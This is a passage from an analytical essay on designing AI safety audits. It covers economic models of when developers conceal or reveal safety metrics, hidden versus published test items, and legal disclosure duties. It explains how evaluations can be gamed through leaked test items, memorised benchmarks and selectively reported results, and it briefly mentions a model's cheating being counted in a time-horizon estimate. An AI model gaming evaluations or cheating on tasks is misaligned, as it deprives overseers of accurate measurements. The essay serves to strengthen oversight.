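Both theorems assume that, above the single price, higher costs are no more common than lower ones. They also assume that the share of tasks below a given cost, divided by the density of tasks at that cost, rises with the cost. Theorem 1 requires some tasks with costs close to the maximum, and Theorem 2 requires some with costs close to zero. Theorem 2 also requires that a 1% increase from the single price raise the share of tasks the agent does by at least 1%.

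### A worked case

Suppose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the task is worth 1.2. This satisfies all the assumptions, though it only just satisfies the one about responsiveness. Without a metric, the principal maximises *p*(1.2 − *p*) by offering 0.6, and the agent does the 60% of tasks that cost less than 0.6.

| What the principal knows | Price | Share of tasks done | Agent's profit | Principal's profit | Total |
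|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 0.6 | 60% | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Which costs are above 0.8 | 1.0 if flagged, otherwise 0.6 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which costs are below 0.2 | 0.2 if flagged, otherwise 0.7 | 70% | 0.145 | 0.45 | 0.595 |

If the agent reveals the metric that flags costs above 0.8, the principal offers 1.0 for flagged tasks and keeps the price of all others at 0.6. The agent then earns an extra 0.02 on tasks it used to decline. Both sides gain, so the agent reveals the metric.

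If the agent reveals the metric that flags costs below 0.2, the price of flagged tasks drops from 0.6 to 0.2, so the agent loses 0.08. The price of the other tasks rises to 0.7, because the principal now knows that they cost more on average, so the agent gains 0.045. Revealing the metric would therefore leave the agent 0.035 worse off, so the agent conceals it, even though revealing it would raise the total from 0.54 to 0.595. The same calculation for other cut-offs shows that the agent conceals any metric with a cut-off below 0.48 and reveals any with a higher one.

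Francetich and Schipper found a similar pattern in a rather different model, in which a buyer offers a menu of quantities and payments without knowing that some sellers' costs are possible. Every high-cost seller points out high costs that the buyer has overlooked, since the menu would otherwise contain nothing for it. But no seller mentions overlooked low costs, because doing so would make all sellers look more expensive by comparison, and a low-cost seller does better under the terms the buyer already offers.

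With three cost levels, even the two lower-cost kinds of seller want the buyer to know about the highest-cost kind, because it makes them look better. But with more than three levels, a lower-cost seller can lose by mentioning high costs, because the buyer may then focus on high-cost sellers and drop the contract that suited the lower-cost one.

### Buying the missing metric

In the worked case, the principal gains 0.09 from the metric that flags cheap tasks, and the agent loses 0.035. A payment of just over 0.035 would therefore persuade the agent to disclose it and leave the principal nearly 0.055 better off. Any payment between 0.035 and 0.09 benefits both.

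The principal can't make an offer for a metric it has never heard of, but it could make a standing promise to pay a fixed share of whatever any new metric turns out to be worth. In this case, a share above 39% would be enough to get the agent to disclose the metric, and a half share would pay the agent 0.045. The promise would also pay for metrics that the agent would have revealed for nothing. With a half share, the principal would pay 0.02 for the metric that flags expensive tasks and get no extra disclosure in return.

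An agent can lose more from disclosing a metric than the principal gains from learning it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, every task is worth 1, and the metric separates two equally common groups of tasks, one with costs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the other from 0.5 to 1.5. Knowing the metric changes the prices but not the share of tasks done. Working through the example shows that the principal gains about 0.016 and the agent loses about 0.023, so no payment could satisfy both.

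### Adding noise

An agent that would rather not reveal a metric exactly might still agree to reveal it roughly. Wang and colleagues model this as garbling, where the principal sees the true reading with some probability and otherwise sees a random draw from the distribution of true readings. The agent chooses the probability in step 1. This noise gives the agent a form of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an outsider can infer about any single entry in the data.

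In one of their examples, the metric separates two equally common groups of tasks with average costs of 0.01 and 0.5, and the task is worth 1. Calculating the profits for a reading that is true with probability 0.75, which is close to the agent's best choice, gives these figures:

| Metric | Agent's profit | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | 0.0802 | 0.54 |
| Garbled | 0.0811 | 0.60 |
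| Revealed exactly | 0.0791 | 0.64 |

If the agent had only the other two options, it would conceal the metric. Garbling leaves both sides better off than concealment does, but the principal gains about 13% and the agent only about 1%, so even a small administrative burden could deter the agent.

Noise doesn't always help. In the worked case above, no amount of noise makes the agent willing to reveal which tasks cost less than 0.2. In other examples, the agent would reveal the exact metric if it couldn't add noise, so allowing noise reduces what the principal learns.

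Garbling also requires the principal to commit to using only the noisy version. Once the principal has seen that version, it knows that the metric exists and may be able to collect the exact readings itself, which would raise its profit from 0.60 to 0.64. An agent that expects this stays silent, because it gets 0.0802 from silence and 0.0791 if the principal obtains the exact readings. An auditor that accepts a noisy figure therefore has to commit not to demand the exact one later, at least for the model under review.

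### An experiment with ride prices

Wang and colleagues tried the model on public data about Uber and Lyft rides in Boston, collected over one week in November 2018. They imagined a rival company trying to win drivers from Lyft without knowing that distance matters for pricing. They used Lyft's price as the driver's cost, since the rival has to beat it. The rival valued each ride at 150, one and a half times the highest cost in the data.

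In the calculations, the drivers would gain by revealing distance, which had a correlation of about 0.36 with the Lyft price. Revealing a metric that matched the price exactly would have left them no profit, but distance was informative enough to change the rival's offers and imprecise enough to leave the drivers some profit.

The researchers then reduced distance to a yes-or-no metric that showed only whether a ride was shorter than some cut-off. As in the theorems, drivers did better by concealing this metric when the cut-off was very low and revealing it when the cut-off was high. For some cut-offs they earned more with the yes-or-no metric than with the full distance, and for some intermediate cut-offs they earned the most by adding noise.

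In a second scenario, the rival was Uber, which already had a simple pricing formula but didn't know Lyft's surge multiplier, the factor by which Lyft raises prices at busy times. Drivers again gained by revealing the multiplier, and they had no reason to conceal it at any of the cut-offs.

The experiment shows that the incentives in the theorems can arise with realistic, untidy costs. It doesn't show whether people or companies act on those incentives, because no driver in the data decided to reveal or conceal anything.

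### When effort follows what the audit can see

Costs in this model are fixed, so noise changes only the prices. But a developer can also change its behavior in response to what an audit measures well. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies an auditor that receives statistics about several kinds of harm, with noise added to protect the people whose records are in the data. The auditor announces in advance how it will divide its follow-up work and how accurate each statistic will be. The developer then puts its effort into the harms the audit is most likely to detect.

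In the paper's numerical example, three kinds of harm each start at 1, and the first matters three times as much as either of the others. If the auditor treats all three alike, the developer reduces each to about 0.84. If the auditor devotes 60% of its follow-up and 80% of the available accuracy to the first harm, the developer reduces that harm to 0.69 and the other two to 0.95. Compared with equal treatment, this lowers total harm weighted by importance from 4.19 to 3.97, as the auditor wanted, but slightly raises the unweighted total, from 2.51 to 2.59.

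Uneven visibility isn't always bad, then, if the auditor chooses it deliberately. But Burnat and Davidson prove that it does damage in a special case, where a developer has a fixed budget for reducing two otherwise identical harms. They measure the gap a developer leaves as the remaining harm, weighted by its importance and by how poorly the audit observes it. A developer that follows the audit leaves a larger gap than one that splits its effort equally, provided that what the audit misses matters at least as much for the less visible harm.

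In simulations, audits designed to anticipate the developer's response narrowed the gap, compared with audits that treated every harm alike, by 5–14% when all harms mattered equally and by 20–44% when some mattered more than others. The simulated developers were built to respond strategically, and nobody has yet tested whether real ones do.

The two models also differ in who controls the noise. In Wang and colleagues' game the agent chooses it, while Burnat and Davidson assume that a regulator or a trusted service sets it and the developer can't change it. They say their method doesn't cover a developer that can degrade the release. A developer that could blur its cybersecurity results while reporting its biology results exactly would also be choosing where it could safely neglect its safeguards.

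### What carries over to AI audits

Wang and colleagues include AI regulators among the evaluators they have in mind, but applying their terms to regulation takes some care. Suppose the "task" is a safeguard that a regulator wants before a release, such as a filter on biology questions. The "cost" is what the developer would lose by adding it, and the "price" is whatever the regulator can grant in return, such as more time, a lighter test plan or relief from another duty.

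On this reading, a developer would volunteer an internal measurement showing that the filter blocks many legitimate researchers, because that would support a case for more generous terms. It would withhold one showing that the filter blocks hardly any for some of its models. Even if both measurements were true, an auditor who relied on volunteered metrics would learn more about the burdens safeguards impose than about where those burdens are small.

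The analogy does not hold when the regulator is deciding whether to allow a release at all. In the model, the principal always wants the task done, and the metric affects only what the principal has to pay. A regulator uses a dangerous-capability metric to decide whether it wants the release, and a developer whose model turns out to be dangerous is not offered a generous price.

A developer's willingness to mention a metric the regulator doesn't know about depends on what the regulator does when it has no evidence. Suppose a launch is worth 1 to the developer, and the metric would show one model in five to be too dangerous to release. If the regulator allows every launch unless it has evidence against it, concealing the metric is worth 1 to the developer and revealing it is worth 0.8 on average. If the regulator blocks every launch until it has evidence of safety, concealing the metric is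 worth 0 and revealing it is still worth 0.8.

The model also rules out lying and selective reporting, both of which are possible in an AI audit. The model's agent chooses before seeing a reading, but a developer usually learns that a metric is informative by running it, and by then it knows whether the result is favorable. An auditor often can't check the reading either.

The principal in the model can also set terms that the agent can only accept or refuse, a power most AI auditors lack. The promise of better terms has little influence on a developer that can choose another auditor or grant less access.

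### Paying developers to propose metrics

Rewarding developers for proposing metrics would probably work best where disclosure has mild consequences. A developer that knows a better harness setting or a fairer way to score refusals loses little by sharing it, so a shorter test plan might be enough of a reward. The reward should depend on how much the metric changes the auditor's conclusions, because a fixed reward for each metric would encourage developers to submit long lists of trivial ones.

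For metrics that could stop a launch, when the auditor offers a reward matters more than how large it is. In the example of the regulator that allows launches by default, the developer expects to lose 0.2 by revealing the metric, so a reward slightly above 0.2 would persuade it to do so before it has tested the model. After the test, a developer with a dangerous model would lose the full value of the launch by revealing the metric, so it would refuse the same reward, and only developers whose models had passed would accept. An auditor should therefore ask for new metrics when it negotiates the agreement, before anyone has run them on the model.

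A single request, however large, may miss some metrics. Francetich and Schipper's survey of earlier work describes a 2024 scheme by Evan Piermont that proceeds in rounds. In each round, the expert can reveal a new aspect of the problem, and the decision-maker can respond with a new contract that accounts for it. An audit agreement could similarly allow its terms to be renegotiated whenever the developer proposes a metric, so that the developer doesn't have to disclose first and hope for better terms later.

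Partial disclosure has a narrower use in safety work than in pricing. A company that sets thousands of ride prices can tolerate errors that cancel out on average, but a regulator deciding on one powerful model can't, because random noise near a danger threshold could easily lead to the wrong decision. It is safer for the developer to report only which of several bands a score falls in. The ride data suggest that agents sometimes prefer this coarse reporting to full disclosure. But the agents in that experiment did well only with certain cut-offs, so the auditor should set the bands rather than the developer.

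### Asking rivals and staff

Once one developer reveals a metric, the auditor can ask the others about it by name. Francetich and Schipper report that Pram and Schipper proposed a systematic version of this in 2025. Several parties describe their situations to a mediator, who sends them all a combined list of every consideration raised. Each can then expand on its first answer, and the process repeats until nobody has anything to add. For an AI audit, the mediator could ask each developer how it judges its models' hacking skills and circulate the combined list of metrics without developers' names or scores. A developer that had left out an important metric would then have to answer a direct question about it.

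Rivals will readily name metrics that make a competitor look worse, but they are much less likely to name one that makes the whole industry look worse, for the same reason that sellers don't tell buyers when their costs are low. If every leading developer knew of a test on which all their models were alarmingly capable, competition wouldn't lead any of them to disclose it.

Employees share this motive less. They know which internal measurements their managers take seriously and don't bear most of the cost of a delayed launch, but company shares and confidentiality agreements may keep them quiet. Outside researchers bear none of that cost, but they know less. Wang and colleagues leave metrics offered by third parties to future work, so their theorems don't predict how much either group would reveal.

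Even an auditor with no such help can ask which measurements the developer looked at before deciding to release the model. Halpern and Piermont describe people who know that they are unaware of something but can't say what it is. An auditor in that position can't name the missing metric, but it can still ask this question. The developer can then keep the metric hidden only by refusing to answer or giving a false answer.

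A neutral expert could settle disputes about whether an answer was complete. Herweg and Schmidt designed such a procedure in 2020 for sellers who notice flaws in a buyer's design. It uses an arbitrator and doesn't require a list of possible flaws in advance. Francetich and Schipper point out that it works only if the parties can verify a flaw afterwards, and studies of real contracts find that they often disagree. Two experts looking at the same model could disagree just as easily about whether an omitted metric would have changed the auditor's conclusion.

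## Choosing who picks the metrics, and whether to announce them

An auditor with a good list of metrics still can't examine all of them. SecureBio, for example, had only four business days with GPT-6 Astra. Someone has to choose which metrics the auditor sees or reruns. The developer or the auditor could choose, a rule could set a public list, or the parties could pick at random. The choice affects how much the auditor learns. If the developer learns early enough which metrics were chosen, the choice also affects how it builds the model.

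### What one result reveals

Suppose a developer has *n* safety metrics, and its model passes each with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The auditor wants to know the total number of passes but sees only one result. The variance, which is the average squared error of the auditor's best guess, measures the auditor's remaining uncertainty. Before the auditor sees any result, each metric contributes 1/4 to the variance, for a total of *n*/4.

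If the auditor sees a metric chosen at random, its result removes that metric's 1/4 and leaves (*n* − 1)/4. The auditor would learn exactly as much by choosing the metric or taking it from a fixed list, because the metrics in this example are interchangeable.

A developer with a free choice shows a pass whenever it has one. A pass then tells the auditor only that the model didn't fail everything, which is true with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. A fail tells the auditor that the total is zero. Averaging over both cases gives a remaining variance of

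*n*(*n* + 1)/4 − *n*²/[4(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)]

The last column of this table covers a credulous auditor, who reads the developer's choice as if a lot had made it.

| Metrics (*n*) | No result | Chosen by lot | Developer picks, sceptical auditor | Developer picks, credulous auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.733 | 1.000 |
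| 5 | 1.250 | 1.000 | 1.048 | 1.344 |
| 10 | 2.500 | 2.250 | 2.476 | 2.740 |

With two metrics, a sceptical auditor learns more if the developer chooses which one to disclose than if it is chosen at random, because a disclosed fail means that the model failed both. With ten, the developer has a pass to show 99.9% of the time, so showing one reveals almost nothing. Random choice becomes the more informative method once there are five metrics.

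The credulous auditor never gains from letting the developer choose. With four metrics, seeing the result doesn't improve its guess, and with five or more, it makes the guess worse. Many of the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiments were similarly credulous when the sender disclosed nothing.

Even a sceptical auditor can misjudge a model if it doesn't know how many metrics exist. If the developer has two metrics and shows a pass, its model has passed two-thirds of them on average. If it has ten, the same pass means the model has passed barely more than the half that the auditor would have assumed anyway. So an auditor who believes there are two metrics when there are ten will overrate the model. Choosing metrics at random also misses any that aren't on the list, but it gives an unbiased picture of those that are.

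In practice, metrics are rarely independent. If a model that passes one test tends to pass the others, auditors learn more from any single result, and it matters less who picked the metric.

Real metrics also differ in importance. Suppose that one of five metrics counts three times as much as each of the others, which makes the initial variance 3.25. Disclosing one metric at random reduces the variance to 2.6 on average. An auditor who knows which metric matters most can reduce it to 1.0 by choosing that one. Letting the developer choose freely reduces it further, to 0.87. The developer would show a pass on the important metric if it had one, so showing any other result reveals that the model failed that metric.

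### Limits on the developer's choice

Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, studied whether a rule-maker should let a party choose freely what to prove when it can prove only some of what it knows. They showed that, under certain circumstances, limiting the party's discretion makes its disclosures more informative and so improves decisions. In the example with equal metrics, replacing the developer's choice with a random draw helps when there are five or more metrics but does harm when there are fewer.

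A rule can also limit discretion without removing it. The auditor can publish the metrics in a ranked order and read a pass on the third as a sign that the model failed the first two. The developer then does best by showing the first metric the model passed, since any later one would imply more failures. Nobody has to enforce the order. The remaining variance is (*n* − 2 + 2¹⁻ⁿ)/4, which is 0.77 with five metrics and 2.0 with ten. This is lower than under either the lot or the unranked choice, though the rule still requires a complete list and a sceptical auditor.

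The ranked list also shows that a developer won't necessarily lead with its most impressive result. *Selected Facts*, a theoretical study of a sender who picks one fact to reveal, similarly finds that in the outcome that is best for the sender, the sender doesn't always reveal the strongest fact in its favour. The receiver therefore has to consider that the sender may be understating its case.

### Asking for a claim and checking part of it

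A developer may state dozens of results in a launch report, but an auditor often has time to rerun only two or three. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) worked out how a listener should use such claims when the speaker wants approval regardless of the truth. In their model, the speaker knows several facts and faces no penalty for lying, and the listener can check only one fact.

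In the paper's opening example, two scores are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose they are safety scores, and the auditor wants to approve a model only if they add up to at least 1. If the auditor ignores the developer, its best rule is to check one score and approve the model if that score is at least 1/2. This rule is wrong a quarter of the time. Asking the developer to state both scores and checking one at random does no better.

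The auditor does better by letting the developer choose which score to show and approving only if that score is at least 2/3. The high threshold offsets the developer's freedom to choose. The error rate falls to 1/6, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can achieve a lower one.

A lot becomes useful when there are three pass/fail metrics and the auditor wants to approve only models that pass at least two. Suppose all eight combinations of results are equally likely. If the auditor approves any developer that can show one pass, it wrongly approves the three combinations with exactly one pass, an error rate of 3/8. The best rule without randomness is wrong in 1/4 of cases. The best rule of all asks the developer to name two metrics that its model passed and checks one of them by lot:

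- A developer with two or three passes names two of them truthfully and always gets approval.
- A developer with one pass names it along with a metric its model failed, and gets approval half the time.
- A developer with no passes always fails the check.

Only developers with a single pass can cause an error. They make up 3/8 of the total and succeed half the time, so the error rate is 3/16.

A penalty for false claims would improve this further. A developer that passes only one metric has a 50% chance of getting caught if it bluffs, so a penalty larger than the value of approval would make bluffing a bad bet. If no one bluffs, the auditor makes no errors, even though it still checks only one metric.

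Randomness helps most when the developer's claim concerns how two results relate. Suppose a developer claims that a model's scores with and without a safety filter differ. The auditor can't verify this from either score alone. If each score can take five equally likely values, checking one at random gives an error rate of 10%, compared with 16% for the best rule without randomness. When all pairs of scores are equally likely and higher is always better, the auditor doesn't need randomness if the average of any two unacceptable pairs is also unacceptable.

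Two further results make these rules easier to use. When there are two facts to check, the best rule needs at most a fair coin to randomize, and its error rate is at most 1/3. The auditor also doesn't have to commit to the rule in advance, because the speaker has an optimal response that makes following the rule optimal for the auditor too. But the model assumes that a check settles whether a claim is true. In an AI audit, a second run can differ from the first even if the developer reported its result honestly, so a random check needs an agreed margin of error.

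### Hiding the test while the model is in training

All these calculations assume the model is already finished. If the developer learns during training which metrics will count, it can improve those and neglect the rest. A published fixed list then becomes a much worse choice than a random draw, even though the two are equally informative for a finished model when the metrics are interchangeable.

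*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer. A "task" is anything that measures performance, from a single prompt to a whole benchmark. A higher score is always better, so the score on a dangerous-capability test could be the share of harmful requests that the model fails to fulfil. The evaluator wants good performance across all tasks, weighted by their importance to society. Neither side knows every task, but the developer may know some that the evaluator doesn't.

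The game has three steps:

1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and how it will calculate the reward.
2. The developer sees this procedure and chooses a model.
3. The evaluator makes any random draw, and the developer receives its score.

The draw is secret, but the procedure is public. Unannounced inspections work on the same principle.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, performance on other tasks doesn't affect the developer's reward. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such set that leaves something out, there is a possible world in which the best-scoring model is not the best model for society. They construct this world by adding one very important task that the evaluator left out. This proves that a fixed list can fail, but not that every fixed list does. Training on the listed tasks may also improve performance on unlisted ones that depend on the same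 skills.

Alternatively, the auditor can keep its tasks private, draw one at random and reward the developer only for its score on that task. The developer's best response is to weight each task by how likely it thinks the auditor is to have it. Suppose there are four safety skills, and the auditor can test two of them. If it publishes its tests, the developer works only on those two skills. If it hides them and the developer thinks any of the four might come up, the developer works on all four, so it also improves at the two the auditor can't test.

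This works only because the developer overestimates what the auditor knows. A developer that finds out which two skills the auditor can test will drop the other two. A hidden draw also can't encourage work on a danger that neither side has thought of.

Truong and colleagues give an upper bound on the resulting loss, which is how far the developer's model falls short of the best one for society. The bound is 4*B* times the total variation distance between society's weights and the developer's beliefs about the test, where *B* is the largest possible difference between two models on any single task. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights, so it runs from 0 for a perfect match, where the loss is also zero, to 1 for no overlap.

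The proof allows two averages taken with different weights to differ by up to 2*B* times the distance, but they can differ by at most *B* times that distance. Correcting this reduces the limit on the loss from 4*B* to 2*B* times the distance.

Older economic modelling also supports some opacity. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, describes a 2018 model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an employer tells a worker that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting performance measures. The worker hedges by putting effort into both. This can work better than the best transparent scheme if the worker is risk-averse and knows better than the employer which measure is easier for them. *Strategic Evaluation* assumes a developer that is indifferent to risk, so a risk-averse developer might spread its effort more widely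 than that model predicts.

### How quickly a hidden test wears out

Drawing one random task may give the developer a good incentive, but it gives the auditor a very noisy score. If each task is pass/fail and a model passes half of them, the standard error is 50 percentage points with one task, about 16 with ten and 5 with a hundred, provided the auditor draws from a much larger pool. An auditor who has to decide about a launch needs to draw many tasks.

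But the developer also learns something about the test from every task drawn. It may see the tasks even if the auditor never publishes them, because a tester using the developer's remote connection has to send each prompt in full, and the developer can log it.

Truong and colleagues model this leakage by assuming that the developer begins with ideal beliefs, in which it knows every task and weights each by its importance to society. In each round it sees *k* tasks and updates those beliefs. After *t* rounds it has seen *kt* tasks. If |*F*| is the number of tasks in existence, the developer gives a weight of *kt*/(*kt* + |*F*|) to what it has seen and the remaining weight to its original beliefs. The loss is therefore at most

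4*B* · *kt*/(*kt* + |*F*|)

As *t* grows, this limit approaches 4*B*. But the loss can't exceed *B*, because no single task can show a bigger difference between two models. The limit is therefore uninformative once it passes *B*, which happens when *kt* exceeds |*F*|/3. With 1,000 tasks and 10 drawn per round, this happens after 33 rounds.

| Rounds | Tasks seen | Weight on tasks seen | Published limit on the loss | Limit with the tighter constant |
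|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% | 0.04*B* | 0.02*B* |
| 10 | 100 | 9% | 0.36*B* | 0.18*B* |
| 33 | 330 | 25% | 0.99*B* | 0.50*B* |
| 34 | 340 | 25% | 1.01*B* (no information) | 0.51*B* |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50% | 2.00*B* (no information) | 1.00*B* |

With the tighter constant, the formula remains informative for 100 rounds. Both versions give only an upper bound, so a test doesn't necessarily stop working at round 34.

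A weekly leaderboard would reach 34 rounds in about eight months. An auditor testing each developer's models five times a year would take nearly seven years, but only if each test used ten tasks. If each of the 322 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test counts as a task in a universe of 1,000, the second use of the test would exceed the published limit.

### Replacing the tasks

Fresh draws don't solve this problem if they always come from the same pool, because the developer gradually learns what the pool contains and omits. Truong and colleagues therefore let the evaluator correct the pool. In each round, the evaluator finds a gap, with larger gaps more likely to be found, and gives a share *ρ* of the test's weight to tasks around that gap.

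The correction moves the test towards what matters to society. It also makes the developer's old observations outdated, so its useful knowledge levels off at *k*/*ρ* tasks. With ten tasks per round and a tenth of the weight replaced each time, the limit is 100 tasks. In a universe of 1,000 tasks, the developer would never put more than about 9% weight on what it had seen, compared with 50% after 100 rounds without replacement.

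The part of the mismatch that was there at the start is multiplied by 1 − *ρ* each round, so it halves about every seven rounds when *ρ* is 0.1. But the guaranteed limit on the loss doesn't fall to zero unless the corrections are very broad, because each narrow correction overweights the area around the latest gap. In one of the paper's examples, where scores range from 0 to 1, the limit levels off at about 0.4.

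The evaluator also has to find the gaps. Truong and colleagues suggest using incident reports, coverage reviews and comparisons of rankings across subsets of the test. In their formal model, users try all kinds of tasks and complain more often about worse failures. That is plausible when a chatbot gives bad legal advice, but much less so for a dangerous skill, because someone who got a chatbot's help planning an attack won't report it.

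Adding tasks also takes work. The paper notes that HELM, a large public evaluation project at Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds each year.

### The experiment with MMLU-Pro

Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. They used 48 AI systems' answers to 13,542 questions to fit a statistical model with eight underlying skills, then used the model to estimate the skills each question requires. The game used a pool of 400 tasks. Four of the skills were hidden, and the evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that required none of them. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills, so getting better at one meant getting worse at another.

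When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer's model fell well short of the best one for society, no matter how many tasks the evaluator published. When the evaluator drew tasks and kept them hidden, the model came close to the best one if the developer knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks. If the developer lacked either that knowledge or enough practice tasks, most of the shortfall remained.

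The researchers then ran the game for 200 rounds. Without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks per round. When the evaluator replaced a tenth or a fifth of the test's weight each round, the loss rose at first and then fell. Drawing many tasks and replacing weight slowly gave the worst results. Truong and colleagues observe that many benchmarks do this by default, publishing every task and rarely updating.

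They also offer a formula for the number of tasks to draw per round:

*k** = *σρ*|*F*| / (√(*ρ*|*F*|) − *σ*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of scores across tasks. The formula balances noise against leakage and applies when *ρ*|*F*| is greater than *σ*². In the simulation, it gave about 10 tasks when the evaluator replaced 1% of the weight per round and about 12 when the evaluator replaced 10%. The best numbers were 3 and 34, respectively. According to the paper, a wide range of choices performed almost equally well at the faster rate, but an auditor should still use the formula only for a rough order of magnitude.

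The experiment used real answers from AI systems to determine which skills each question needed, but it simulated the developer. This developer spread its effort when it didn't know what a test contained because the researchers had programmed it to maximise its expected score. The experiment therefore can't show whether real companies would do the same.

### The case against hidden tests

A strong practical reason for secrecy is that models may memorise public tests. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken* cites a finding that GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from a programming competition site but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older ones. But when a test is hidden, everyone else has to trust the people who run it.

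Other researchers can't replicate the result, look for patterns in the model's errors or check that the test measures what its name implies. Outsiders wouldn't know if a benchmark advertised as a test of general intelligence consisted mostly of programming questions.

The organisation running the test may also have its own interests. Scale AI, for example, runs the private SEAL leaderboards and sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues warn that this data could resemble the tests closely enough to give Scale AI's clients an advantage. Nobody outside the company can rule this out without seeing both the training data and the tests.

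The developer also loses the ability to contest a bad result when it has never seen the questions. An answer key may contain errors, and a harness may prevent a model from using abilities it has. OpenAI could argue against the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness because the harness and some of the games were public. If an auditor's secret test can delay a launch, the developer will want a similar chance to object, and a court or regulator may well require one.

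Some people conclude that everything should be public and that evaluators should deal with memorisation by continually adding tasks. This would remove the incentive created by the hidden draw, and it would require new tasks faster than projects such as HELM have managed to supply them. Others would keep everything secret, because large models can memorise almost anything and a spoiled measurement is useless. Outsiders could not then tell a well-built test from a poor one.

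### Public design with private items

Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a test's design while its content stays private. The design consists of what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The content consists of the questions, answer keys and scoring procedure.

The SAT, a college admission test in the United States, has long worked this way. The College Board keeps live questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST tests face recognition software on images that the companies don't see until the test is over, and sometimes not even then. It publishes its protocols, error rates and findings about demographic bias, and any company may submit software. People also trust NIST's results more because it is a government body with nothing to sell.

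HELM publishes its prompts, model outputs and scoring scripts, so anyone can check its work, but developers can also train on the published material. HELM does withhold some medical items to protect patients' confidentiality.

The proposal is inconsistent about whether scoring rules should be disclosed. The paper's definition of private content includes the rule for combining answers into a score, and it criticises Chatbot Arena for using a known rating formula that companies can exploit. Elsewhere it lists scoring criteria among the things that transparency requires. For AI audits, disclosing them seems better. For example, a reader who didn't know how METR counted cheating couldn't have made sense of its time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

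Publishing the design also weakens the incentive that secrecy creates. In *Strategic Evaluation*, the developer works on skills the auditor can't test because the developer doesn't know which skills those are. It could learn this from a detailed public design. An auditor can keep much of the benefit of secrecy by publishing a broad scope, such as every kind of cyberattack that concerns it, without disclosing the areas where it has few or no tests. But when it reports the result, it has to avoid claiming that it covered the whole scope.

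A workable division for an AI audit might look like this:

| Part of the test | Who sees it, and when |
|---|---|
| Dangers in scope, and the evidence that the test measures them | Public, before testing |
| Rules for refusals, cheating, retries and failed runs | Public, before testing |
| Procedure for drawing items | Public, before testing |
| Items and answer keys in use | Auditor and a confidential reviewer |
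| Number of items in each area | Auditor and a confidential reviewer, then readers of the result in broad terms |
| Retired items that are safe to release | Public, after replacement |

The confidential reviewer can help address some of the objections to hidden tests. If the auditor gives the reviewer a sealed copy of the test before starting, the auditor can't quietly drop items after seeing the scores. A developer that disputes a result could ask the reviewer to check particular answers without seeing the other questions. Releasing retired items would also let outside researchers look for errors, though some biology and cybersecurity questions will always be too hazardous to publish.

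### A simulated market with private tests

Private items change results even when developers don't react to the secrecy. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models made monthly decisions for the developers, regulator and funders over 40 rounds. In others, fixed rules made those decisions.

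Each simulated AI system had six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and work as an agent. The thirteen benchmarks and the customers weighted those abilities differently. The researchers measured the gap between a system's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most closely matched the benchmark.

In the runs with language models, this gap shrank on ten benchmarks when the evaluator switched from public to private tests. It widened on the other three (Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning) in all ten runs. When fixed rules made the decisions, the gap shrank on nine of the thirteen benchmarks.

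Dave and colleagues assumed that private items would weight the abilities somewhat differently from the public ones. Clinical Reasoning mainly tested knowledge, with a weight of 0.65 on that ability. Its private version gave more credit for reasoning, where the systems were stronger because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded reasoning. Scores therefore rose, but the systems were no more useful to customers who needed medical knowledge.

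In a control condition, the evaluator hid the items but kept the original weights. The consistent pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40–70% of runs. In the runs with fixed rules, the change in scoring weights accounted for 93–96% of the effect. The developers' abilities hardly changed on most benchmarks.

So the simulation doesn't confirm the prediction in *Strategic Evaluation* that secrecy leads developers to spread their effort, but it doesn't refute the prediction either, since the developers weren't instructed to aim at the private tests.

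The results also depend on choices the researchers made, including the weights and the six abilities. When they added a test of specialist knowledge to the opening set of benchmarks, the gaps on Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the runs with fixed rules. When they counted only customers who cared most about safety, the gaps on four of the thirteen benchmarks switched between shrinking and widening. Dave and colleagues treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses. It leaves out the internal danger tests that developers use to decide whether to launch.

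The hypothesis most useful to an auditor is that the private items require different skills from those in the published design. The confidential reviewer can easily check this before relying on the items. For example, a virology test might claim to measure practical laboratory knowledge but have private questions that a model can answer by reasoning alone. A high score would then overstate the danger, and a low score could come from a model that knows a lot about laboratory work but reasons poorly.

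## Writing a legal duty to disclose

Without a law, a developer can decline to take part in an audit, however well the auditor chooses its metrics. A statute can require developers to take part, but its drafters have to describe the results that must be disclosed in terms that also cover tests not yet invented.

### Four ways to word the duty

METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is a good test case for a disclosure duty because it was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

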